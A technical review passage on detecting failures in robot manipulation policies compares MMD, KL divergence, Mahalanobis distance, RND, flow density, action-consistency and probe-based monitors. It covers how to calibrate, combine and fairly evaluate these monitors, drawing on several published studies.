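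Even a low failure rate on familiar inputs matters if most rollouts are familiar. Suppose a robot attempts 900 familiar boxes and 100 unfamiliar ones. At the success rates that Agia and colleagues measured, 81 of the familiar attempts and 59 of the unfamiliar ones would fail. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar box and nothing else would miss 58% of the failures.

Some of these failures happen because the policy has not mastered the task, so it can fail even when its observations closely match the training data. He et al. also tested a very simple policy that finds the training image closest to the current one, pixel by pixel, and replays the actions recorded with it. At familiar cup positions, it retrieved the right recording every time but completed the task in only 63% of rollouts.

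A monitor can predict such failures from earlier observations only if they are more likely in some familiar states than in others. For example, if a policy tends to fail on the largest boxes in its training range, the embeddings of failed and successful rollouts differ, and a predictor trained on failed rollouts could learn the pattern. Distance from the reference sample is the wrong measure here because both kinds of rollout are familiar.

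A policy can also fail because it samples an unlucky action. Römer and colleagues describe a rollout's outcome as depending on its starting conditions, chance in how the surroundings respond, and the actions the policy happens to sample. Suppose that 0.3% of the action chunks a policy generates for familiar boxes would bend a lid. If each rollout runs for 30 cycles, 8.6% of rollouts would include at least one such chunk. Before the policy draws the bad chunk, no monitor can tell that rollout from a successful one, whatever its sensors.

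A monitor can still check the chunk after the policy draws it and before the robot moves. STAC is poorly suited to this because it compares whole batches of chunks, and the distribution that produced the bad chunk has not changed. Comparing the chosen chunk with the rest of its batch would be more direct, but a rare chunk may be a good alternative route.

### Differences that never reach the embedding

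Suppose a robot carries two bottles that look identical, but one is wet. The camera images match until the wet bottle slips, so no test on those images can give an earlier warning. However, a touch sensor in the fingertips could detect the bottle starting to slide, and the motors might register a change in load. Agia and colleagues mention earlier systems for detecting manipulation failures that combined vision with touch and readings of the robot's own position.

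The tests can miss an event in the same way if it happens between observations. If a policy takes an observation every 0.8 seconds, a knock that lasts 0.3 seconds can begin and end between two of them. If the knock doesn't visibly move anything, neither image shows it. A faster camera or a contact sensor could detect it.

In other cases the camera records the difference but the policy's encoder discards it. The lost detail cannot affect the robot's actions, but it can affect what those actions achieve. For example, if a box with a slightly bent hinge has the same embedding as a normal box, the policy makes the same movements and the lid jams. Every kernel and density estimate gives the two boxes the same score because their inputs are identical. Similarly, if a VAE encodes an unfamiliar image as its prior, the image's KL score is zero.

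An earlier layer or a separate image encoder may retain the missing detail. When Agia and colleagues' policy failed on familiar boxes, distances in the policy's own embedding missed most of the failures that CLIP and ResNet-18 distances detected. This may be because the camera images contained information missing from the policy's embedding, which came from a point cloud. Such failures were rare, so the comparison rests on only a few.

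Detectors that work by reconstructing the camera image can also miss hazards. *InFeR* (2025), which concerns robots that navigate by camera, reports that these detectors struggle with blocked paths that have few visual features. This is probably because a blank surface is easy to reconstruct, so the error stays small even when the surface blocks the robot's path. A depth sensor would measure the obstacle directly. *InFeR* instead builds its detectors into the navigation policy, and they outperformed existing methods in its tests.

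### Familiar frames in the wrong context or order

A robot may do a familiar task well when the operator wanted a different one. Suppose the training data include successful rollouts of picking up the milk and of picking up the ketchup. If the operator asks for the milk and the robot picks up the ketchup, the images look just like those of a successful ketchup rollout. A test that compares them with a reference pooled over all instructions is therefore unlikely to flag the failure.

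A test could still catch this failure, because the combination of instruction and images is unusual even though each is familiar. Comparing the images only with those from rollouts that had the same instruction would expose the mistake. Using the VLA's multimodal embedding is less reliable, because if the policy ignored the instruction, the embedding may hardly reflect it either. *VLA-FAIL* monitors both the policy's last-layer features and the consistency of its plans, and its stated limitations include failures in which the policy ignores an instruction or confidently stops.

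A stalled robot presents a similar problem over time. Scores for single frames can miss the stall, but a window test or a reference matched by elapsed time can expose it. The size of the planned movements may also help, since a stalled policy may well plan unusually small ones. *ActProbe* (2026) monitors this size along with the consistency between plans. Consistency alone is a poor guide to stalls because a policy that keeps planning to stay still is perfectly consistent.

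MMD and KL divergence also ignore the order of the frames in a window. If a robot places a cup on a shelf and then takes it back to the table, many frames from the second movement will resemble those from the first, in reverse order. Shuffling or reversing a window leaves both distances unchanged, so no choice of kernel or bandwidth will help as long as each point represents one frame. A designer can capture the direction of movement by joining the embeddings of two consecutive frames into one point. But this doubles the length of each vector, and distributions of longer vectors are harder to compare using a small window.

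A test over a long window can miss a brief anomaly, such as a half-second collision, because normal frames dilute it. A shorter window or a single-frame score could still reveal it.

### Steady actions that do not complete the task

In 2024, Agia and colleagues ran an experiment on what they call task-progression failures, in which the robot's actions stay consistent but the task makes no progress. The robot might put an object in the wrong place, drift away or stop. STAC should miss many of these failures, so Sentinel uses a vision-language model (VLM) to judge progress.

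The VLM receives a video of the rollout so far at about one frame per second, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Its instructions are to write questions about the robot and the objects, answer them from the video, assess the progress, and then choose between "ok" and "failure". The time limit matters because a slow robot and a stuck one can look the same halfway through. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the VLM does.

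The experiment used two simulated tasks, covering an object with a cloth and closing a box. Changes in object position or box size mainly caused task-progression failures. In the cloth task, the robot tended to let go before the cloth reached the object. These results are for the MMD version of STAC.

| Task | Failures detected by STAC | Failures detected by the VLM | Failures detected by Sentinel | False-alarm rate, STAC | False-alarm rate, Sentinel |
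|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering an object | 12% | 85% | 88% | 7% | 11% |
| Closing the box | 65% | 88% | 96% | 3% | 14% |

Across both tasks, STAC detected 44% of the failures and Sentinel detected 93%. The published percentages are consistent with 86 failures in total, of which STAC detected 38 and Sentinel 80. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, nearly all of these failures came from unfamiliar scenes. Judging from the percentages, only seven of the 86 happened under training conditions, and STAC detected all seven. The experiment therefore shows that a test on actions can miss a failure when the actions are steady, but not that the observations looked normal. The published results for these failures include no embedding distances. A test on embeddings might have detected many of them, since the object was somewhere new from the first frame.

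The VLM needed the order of events to judge progress. When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the latest image of the box task, it flagged every successful rollout, because a single image does not show whether the lids had been open before. With video, it flagged 9% of the successes in their main box experiment. On the cloth task, GPT-4o flagged 95% of successes even with video, so the result in the table comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a majority vote over three prompts. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

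The VLM's alarms also came late. In failed rollouts with unfamiliar boxes, its average detection time was 22 seconds, against a time limit of 24. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, and the detection times appear to exclude this delay because they come from recorded rollouts. On a live robot, the answer to a question asked at 22 seconds would arrive about 12 seconds after the time limit. That may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled, and Agia and colleagues use the VLM only for failures they consider less urgent.

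### Memorised actions in unfamiliar scenes

He and colleagues propose that a diffusion policy trained on a small dataset works like a lookup table, which would explain why its actions stay steady in unfamiliar scenes. On this account, the policy finds the training observation most similar to the current one and reproduces the actions recorded with it, barely adapting them to the new scene.

To test this, they recorded one demonstration of grasping a cup at each of 30 positions and trained a standard diffusion policy on them. They then placed the cup between the training positions, moved it gradually into an area without demonstrations, and added distractions such as tools and new shadows. In the most extreme cases, they replaced the view from the fixed camera with a picture of a cat or a dog.

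They compared each planned movement with the two nearest training movements, using the score

similarity = 1 − (distance to the nearest training movement) / (distance between the two nearest training movements)

The score is 1 for an exact copy of a training movement and 0.5 for a movement halfway between two of them. If the two training movements are 4 cm apart on average and the planned one is 0.2 cm from the nearer, the score is 0.95. A policy that adapted to a cup halfway between two training positions should score near 0.5, but this policy closely copied one of the neighbouring demonstrations and scored close to 1. The score also stayed close to 1 with distractions, and even with the cat and dog pictures the policy produced movements from its training data. In unfamiliar scenes, it often repeated the same one or two movements.

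The score measures whether the policy is copying a training movement, but a copied movement can be wrong for the scene. In seven altered scenes with the cup at a training position, the policy recalled the right movement in five and the wrong one in two. When it recalls a wrong movement, the robot may move smoothly along a path that was correct for a different cup position. If it recalls the same recording in every cycle, its successive plans agree and STAC's score stays low. Comparing the policy's actions with the training actions wouldn't reveal the error either, because the two are nearly identical.

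A test on observations has an advantage here. He et al. built an explicit lookup policy with its own image encoder. The policy flags a scene when the scene's similarity to the closest training example falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it flagged all seven altered scenes when the embedding contained only images, but only five when the embedding also contained the robot's pose. The familiar pose probably made the unfamiliar images look less unusual. With a threshold of 0.75 and images only, the policy flagged two scenes and recalled the right movement in the other five.

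He and colleagues limit their conclusion to small datasets, and a policy trained on more varied data may adapt its actions better. Copying also can't explain every failure of a small policy, since STAC detected 99% of the failures with unfamiliar boxes, where the policy often changed its plan.

Later work provides some evidence of memorisation in a much larger policy. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes a "Phantom Grasp" failure in OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA. When the camera or the robot's starting position changes, the policy identifies the right object but moves towards an average position from its training data. This differs slightly from copying one demonstration, but it would also produce steady movements that don't fit the scene. *VLA-FAIL* found a matching pattern in its two scores. Feature distance tended to detect more failures than plan consistency when the policy fell back on default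 actions or repeated the same attempt endlessly.

### Does every failure eventually look unusual?

One objection to the equal-rates argument is that a failed task often looks different by the end, because a lid is still open or a cup is on the floor. For familiar boxes, the CLIP and ResNet-18 distances detected every failure, but only after an average of 15.7 and 17.9 seconds out of 24. The policy's own embedding detected only a few failures, after 16.3 seconds. STAC with MMD needed only 7.2 seconds, so the policy's actions indicated failure much earlier than its observations did.

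The late alarms may have depended on elapsed time as much as on the images, because each embedding score was a running total and failed rollouts last longer. A timer set to the longest normal duration would catch the same failures without any embeddings. *VLA-FAIL* similarly measures delay as if the operator discovers a missed failure at the time limit.

The equal-rates argument also applies to each part of a rollout. Until the observations in failed rollouts begin to differ from those in successful ones, the monitor is just as likely to have raised an alarm in either group. A useful warning has to come after that point and before the harm. A robot that has stalled beside a lid loses only a little time if the alarm comes at 18 seconds. But a cup that slips from a height of one metre reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, possibly before the policy takes its next observation, in which case the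 first unusual image would show a broken cup.

Some failures leave traces before anything visibly goes wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* reports that training on the part of a rollout before the failure improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative, at the same false-alarm rate. When a cup slips without any warning in the data, the only remaining protection is physical, such as a firmer grip or a lower carrying height.

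## Comparing and combining detectors

MMD and KL divergence compare two sets of points. Most other detectors score a single observation, so they don't have to wait for a test window to fill, and some are trained on examples of failure. The right choice depends on what data the designer has, which parts of the policy the monitor can read, and how quickly it must respond.

### How the rival scores work

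Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean and covariance of the reference data. *VLA-FAIL* applies it to the last features that a VLA computes before its actions, with one vector for each future action in the chunk. The monitor compares each vector with training vectors from the same position in the chunk and uses the largest squared distance. It keeps the VLA's starting random numbers fixed, as Ruiz and colleagues do.

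Random network distillation (RND) is the two-network score that Römer and colleagues use. One network keeps its random starting weights, the other is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs, and the score is the trained network's error. The error on an unfamiliar input is not guaranteed to be large, because the trained network may happen to be accurate there too.

A learned flow density relies on a network that gradually transforms familiar embeddings into standard normal noise. The monitor passes each new embedding through the same network and uses the squared length of the result as its score. For embeddings of 64 numbers, familiar observations should score about 64, and usually between 44 and 88, so a score of 150 would be very unusual. Xu and colleagues, who proposed this score, also tested the full probability density. Computing that density requires estimating how much the transformation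 stretches the space around each embedding, which is hard in many dimensions.

A probe is a small network trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. It can learn which unfamiliar conditions are harmless and which familiar ones are risky, but someone has to collect failed rollouts first.

All these methods need successful rollouts to set the threshold. Their other requirements differ.

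| Score | Other data | Access to the policy | Computation while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Training data or successful rollouts | Embeddings or internal features | 1 to 3 ms per cycle |
| RND | Training data or successful rollouts | Embeddings | One pass through two small networks |
| Flow density | Training data or successful rollouts | Embeddings | 33 to 40 ms per step |
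| Trained probe | Labelled successes and failures | Actions or internal features | About 3 ms per call |
| MMD between action plans | None | Many sampled actions per observation | 1.45 s per step |
| MMD or KL on a window of embeddings | Training data or successful rollouts | Embeddings | A few hundred comparisons per frame, after the window fills |

The times come from different policies and computers, so only large differences mean much. Xu and colleagues timed both flow density and MMD, using 256 action chunks per step for MMD. *VLA-FAIL* reports the time for Mahalanobis distance, which includes a check on the consistency of the plans, and *ActProbe* reports the time for the probe.

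### MMD on actions against other scores

Three recent comparisons include MMD only through STAC, which applies it to the policy's consecutive action plans. A fourth, *ActProbe*, does not include MMD. None of the four tested MMD on observation embeddings or reported results for KL divergence, so their results don't establish how either would rank as a test on observations.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, in normal conditions and after a camera moved up 10 cm partway through. For one type of policy, they made 16 comparisons using two measures of accuracy. The flow density was among the best three scores in 11 of them, RND in 10 and STAC in 9. The flow density came first in 9 or 10 (the paper gives both figures) and STAC in 4. STAC usually detected failures only after a successful rollout would have ended, partly because it compares a running total with a constant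 threshold. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their real-robot tests because it took too long to compute.

Römer and colleagues compared detectors on three simulated tasks and two real ones. Their own system, FIPER, combines RND on the policy's embeddings with the entropy of its sampled actions. To compute the entropy, FIPER draws a batch of action chunks and sorts the predicted gripper positions for each future step into small cells. The entropy is 1 bit if the chunks split evenly between two cells, however far apart the cells are, and 3 bits if they spread evenly over eight. When the policy chooses between two good routes, the entropy therefore falls from 1 bit to 0, whereas STAC's score rises.

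These are averages over the five tasks. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum task length and covers only detected failures.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 52% | 17% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Flow density on embeddings | 55% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| RND on embeddings | 89% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Action entropy | 92% | 44% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
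| FIPER (RND and entropy) | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

STAC and RND have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but STAC misses about half the failures, while RND wrongly flags more than half the successes. Comparing them at the same false-alarm rate would be more informative.

Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. STAC detected only 9% of failures when the robot sorted blocks, a task that can be done well in several different orders. On PushT, it scored highest of any method on the measure that gives more credit for early detection.

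In the *VLA-FAIL* experiments, STAC's performance depended heavily on the policy. *VLA-FAIL* tested two VLAs, Pi0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts for each combination of policy and task. STAC ran on recorded rollouts and used 32 chunks per observation. Detectors were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores, on average, the share of rollouts that failed. With Pi0.5, STAC averaged 0.78 over the six tasks and the paper's own combined detector averaged 0.77. With X-VLA, STAC averaged 0.48 and the combined detector 0.94. STAC scored 0.98 on one X-VLA task but no more than 0.59 on the other five. Because the results differ so much between policies, it is unwise to rank MMD from tests on only one.

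### Features, windows and tuning

*VLA-FAIL* also compared three novelty scores on the same features, which isolates the effect of the score. The averages in the table cover the six real tasks, and the last column gives the preparation time for one of those tasks.

| Score | Precision-recall area, X-VLA | Precision-recall area, Pi0.5 | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 70 minutes |
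| RND | 0.92 | 0.73 | 153 minutes |
| Flow density | 0.90 | 0.76 | 183 minutes |

The three scores performed similarly, but changes to the features had large effects. When the random numbers varied instead of staying fixed, RND's result for Pi0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49. On a kitchen task with X-VLA, using one mean and covariance for all positions in the action chunk lowered the result for Mahalanobis distance from 1.00 to 0.67. When time is limited, improving the features is therefore a better first step than trying a more elaborate score. All three scores are computed from single observations, so the experiment doesn't show whether testing a window of observations would help.

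Detection results also depend on how a monitor combines scores over time. Agia and colleagues reported that STAC detected 95% of failures with eight actions per cycle. Römer and colleagues used PushT data from those experiments, also with eight actions per cycle, and found that STAC detected 49%. One likely reason is that they replaced the running total, which detects failures late, with a sliding window. Scoring only the latest step flagged most of the successful rollouts. A sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

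Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on the test tasks. This makes every method look better than it would on new rollouts, and it probably favours FIPER because FIPER had two window lengths to adjust instead of one.

### Probes trained on failures

*ActProbe* tests whether a probe can predict failure from actions alone. The probe receives the difference between overlapping parts of consecutive action chunks, the size of the current chunk and the elapsed time. A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters uses the history of these inputs to estimate the probability of failure. In training, each step gets its label from the final outcome of its rollout, so even the normal-looking start of a failed rollout counts as failure.

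The main comparison was with the SAFE probes, which take a VLA's internal features as input and also learn from labelled rollouts. All the trained detectors used 50 rollouts per task. The table gives the AUROC over the first quarter of each rollout, averaged over the three policy-benchmark combinations where all three methods were tested on both kinds of task.

| Detector | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
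|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAFE (the MLP version) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Single-chunk consistency, no failure data | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Training on labelled failures helped both probes on tasks in the training data. On new tasks, SAFE did worse than the consistency score, which needs no failure data. Internal features describe both the scene and the robot's behaviour, and the paper suggests that small probes overfit to the scene. The consistency score comes from STAC but compares one action chunk with the next, so it does not use MMD.

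The early AUROCs may be too high for every method. If successful rollouts end as soon as the task is complete, they are shorter than failed ones, and their first quarter is shorter too. The evaluation takes the highest score in that quarter, so failed rollouts have more steps to reach a high score. Comparing all rollouts after the same number of seconds would avoid this.

### When to use MMD or KL divergence

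MMD suits comparisons between sets of rollouts, such as last month's and this month's, or those from two warehouses. The operator can wait for the result, so there is time to collect hundreds of widely spaced frames. MMD can then detect changes in the shape of the distribution that a comparison of means would miss. Using MMD to compare action plans is also reasonable if the policy can generate many chunks quickly, though a designer should test how it compares with action entropy and single-chunk consistency.

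Mahalanobis distance is a better starting point for an alarm during a rollout. It works on one frame, takes little compute, and did about as well as RND and flow density on the same features. MMD is worth trying on a window of observations if the failures of interest change the mix of observations, as a stall does.

KL divergence is most convenient when the model already outputs probability distributions, as many world models do. For tests on a window of observations, KL divergence is better than MMD if brief collisions are the main concern and corrupted images are rare.

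### Combining two detectors

Suppose a designer tests an observation detector and an action detector on 100 failed and 200 successful rollouts. Each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both detectors fire in 60 of the failures and two of the successes, always at the same moment.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Observation detector alone | 80 of 100 | 10 of 200 |
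| Action detector alone | 70 of 100 | 10 of 200 |
| Either detector fires | 90 of 100 | 18 of 200 |
| Both fire at once | 60 of 100 | 2 of 200 |

Raising an alarm when either detector fires increases detections, but the false-alarm rate rises to 9%. The combined rate can never exceed the sum of the two separate rates, so a designer who wants to guarantee at most δ can split δ between the detectors. For δ = 5%, each could have 2.5%, or the more useful one could have 4% and the other 1%. A smaller share means a higher threshold, so each detector will catch fewer failures than it would with all of δ. It also requires more data, because a conformal threshold needs at least 39 calibration rollouts to guarantee 2.5%, compared with 19 for 5%.

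Requiring both detectors to fire reduces both false alarms and detections. If each detector's false alarm rate is at most 5%, the combination's is too, since they cannot both fire more often than either one fires. The actual false alarm rate may be much lower, as it is here, which leaves room to lower the thresholds and recover some detections.

A designer can also calibrate the combination directly. Dividing each score by its own provisional threshold puts the two on a common scale. The larger ratio exceeds 1 when either detector fires, and the smaller one exceeds 1 only when both do. The designer can use the ratio that matches the chosen rule as a single score, record its highest value in each rollout of a fresh calibration set, and set the threshold from those values. This limits the false-alarm rate to δ without dividing δ between the detectors.

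FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high. With constant thresholds, Römer and colleagues found that this rule detected 59% of failures with a 13% false-alarm rate, while raising an alarm when either score was high detected 93% with a 57% false-alarm rate. With their more sensitive time-varying thresholds, requiring both scores to be high detected 91% of failures with a 35% false-alarm rate, and requiring only one detected 100% with a 95% false-alarm rate.

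*VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm when either the feature distance or the inconsistency between plans exceeds its threshold. On a drawer task with Pi0.5, feature distance detected 61% of failures and plan inconsistency detected 50%, with false-alarm rates of 12% and 25%. Together they detected 69%, with a false-alarm rate of 33%. Each threshold was meant to keep false alarms to about 5%, but was set using only 20 rollouts.

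Römer and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that real failures usually combine unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions, while *VLA-FAIL* justifies its rule by reporting that its two scores detect different kinds of failure. The test data may explain part of the disagreement, because most of Römer and colleagues' rollouts took place in altered conditions, where a novelty detector often raises an alarm and a second check is valuable. Their rule would miss a policy that confidently repeats a memorised movement in a new scene, as well as failures in which every observation looks normal.

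### A fair test

In a fair test, each whole rollout belongs to only one of the reference sample, the calibration set and the test set, so that near-duplicate frames never appear in more than one of them. Bandwidths, window lengths and rules for combining detectors are chosen on a fourth set of rollouts, so that the test set does not influence these choices.

The test set should contain all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar conditions with success or failure. Römer and colleagues report average scores for these groups, and both of FIPER's scores were higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in unfamiliar ones, as they should be. But averages don't show how many rollouts would cross a threshold. Another detector in the study, based on distance to the nearest cluster of familiar embeddings, also separated the averages well, yet it raised false alarms in 76% of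 successes. Evaluators should therefore report the detection rate for each group of failures and the false-alarm rate for each group of successes.

Failures in familiar conditions are usually the hardest to collect. In Römer and colleagues' sorting task, the policy succeeded in 89 of 100 test rollouts in familiar conditions, leaving 11 failures. If a detector caught nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 48% to 98%. If it caught 45 of 50, the interval would run from 78% to 97%. Collecting 50 such failures would take about 450 rollouts at this success rate.

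These intervals should be based on the number of rollouts, not the number of frames or random seeds. In Römer and colleagues' results for the chair-pushing task, STAC's accuracy has a standard deviation of zero across five seeds, although the test had only 20 rollouts. Repeating a fixed calculation on the same recordings gives the same accuracy each time, but accuracy might differ on new recordings.

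Detection delays can be compared only if the detectors have similar false-alarm rates and each missed failure counts as detected at the time limit. *VLA-FAIL* averages this delay over a range of precision levels, so the result does not depend on one threshold. An operator would also want the delay at the threshold the robot will use.

To test whether MMD or KL divergence helps, a designer should compute every score from the same embeddings and calibrate it on the same rollouts. The comparison should include the average Mahalanobis distance over the same window. If MMD does no better than this average, any advantage it has over single-frame scores probably comes from using a window. A timer that raises an alarm when a rollout exceeds the longest normal duration is another useful baseline.

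### What an alarm should trigger

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Slowing down delays the task by a few seconds, while asking a person for help interrupts their work. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warnings may justify more false alarms in surgery or in assembly work shared with people. In a warehouse, fewer and later alarms may be better because a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm.

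Suppose a robot performs 1,000 rollouts a day, of which 950 succeed, and a person needs two minutes to check each alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the person spends about 95 minutes a day checking false alarms. Limiting this to 20 minutes requires a rate of about 1%, which takes at least 99 calibration rollouts to guarantee. If each alarm instead slows the robot and adds ten seconds, a 5% rate adds about eight minutes a day.

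In the two-detector example, the robot could slow down when either detector fires and stop to ask for help when both do. It would slow down in 18 of the 200 successful rollouts and stop in two of them. Among the 100 failures, it would slow down in 90 and stop in 60. Slowing down reduces the force of a collision and gives a person or a second check more time to act, but it does not prevent a failure by itself.

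If the robot slows down after an alarm, its timing no longer matches that of normal rollouts, so the designer should calibrate the stopping threshold on rollouts in which the slowdown was active.
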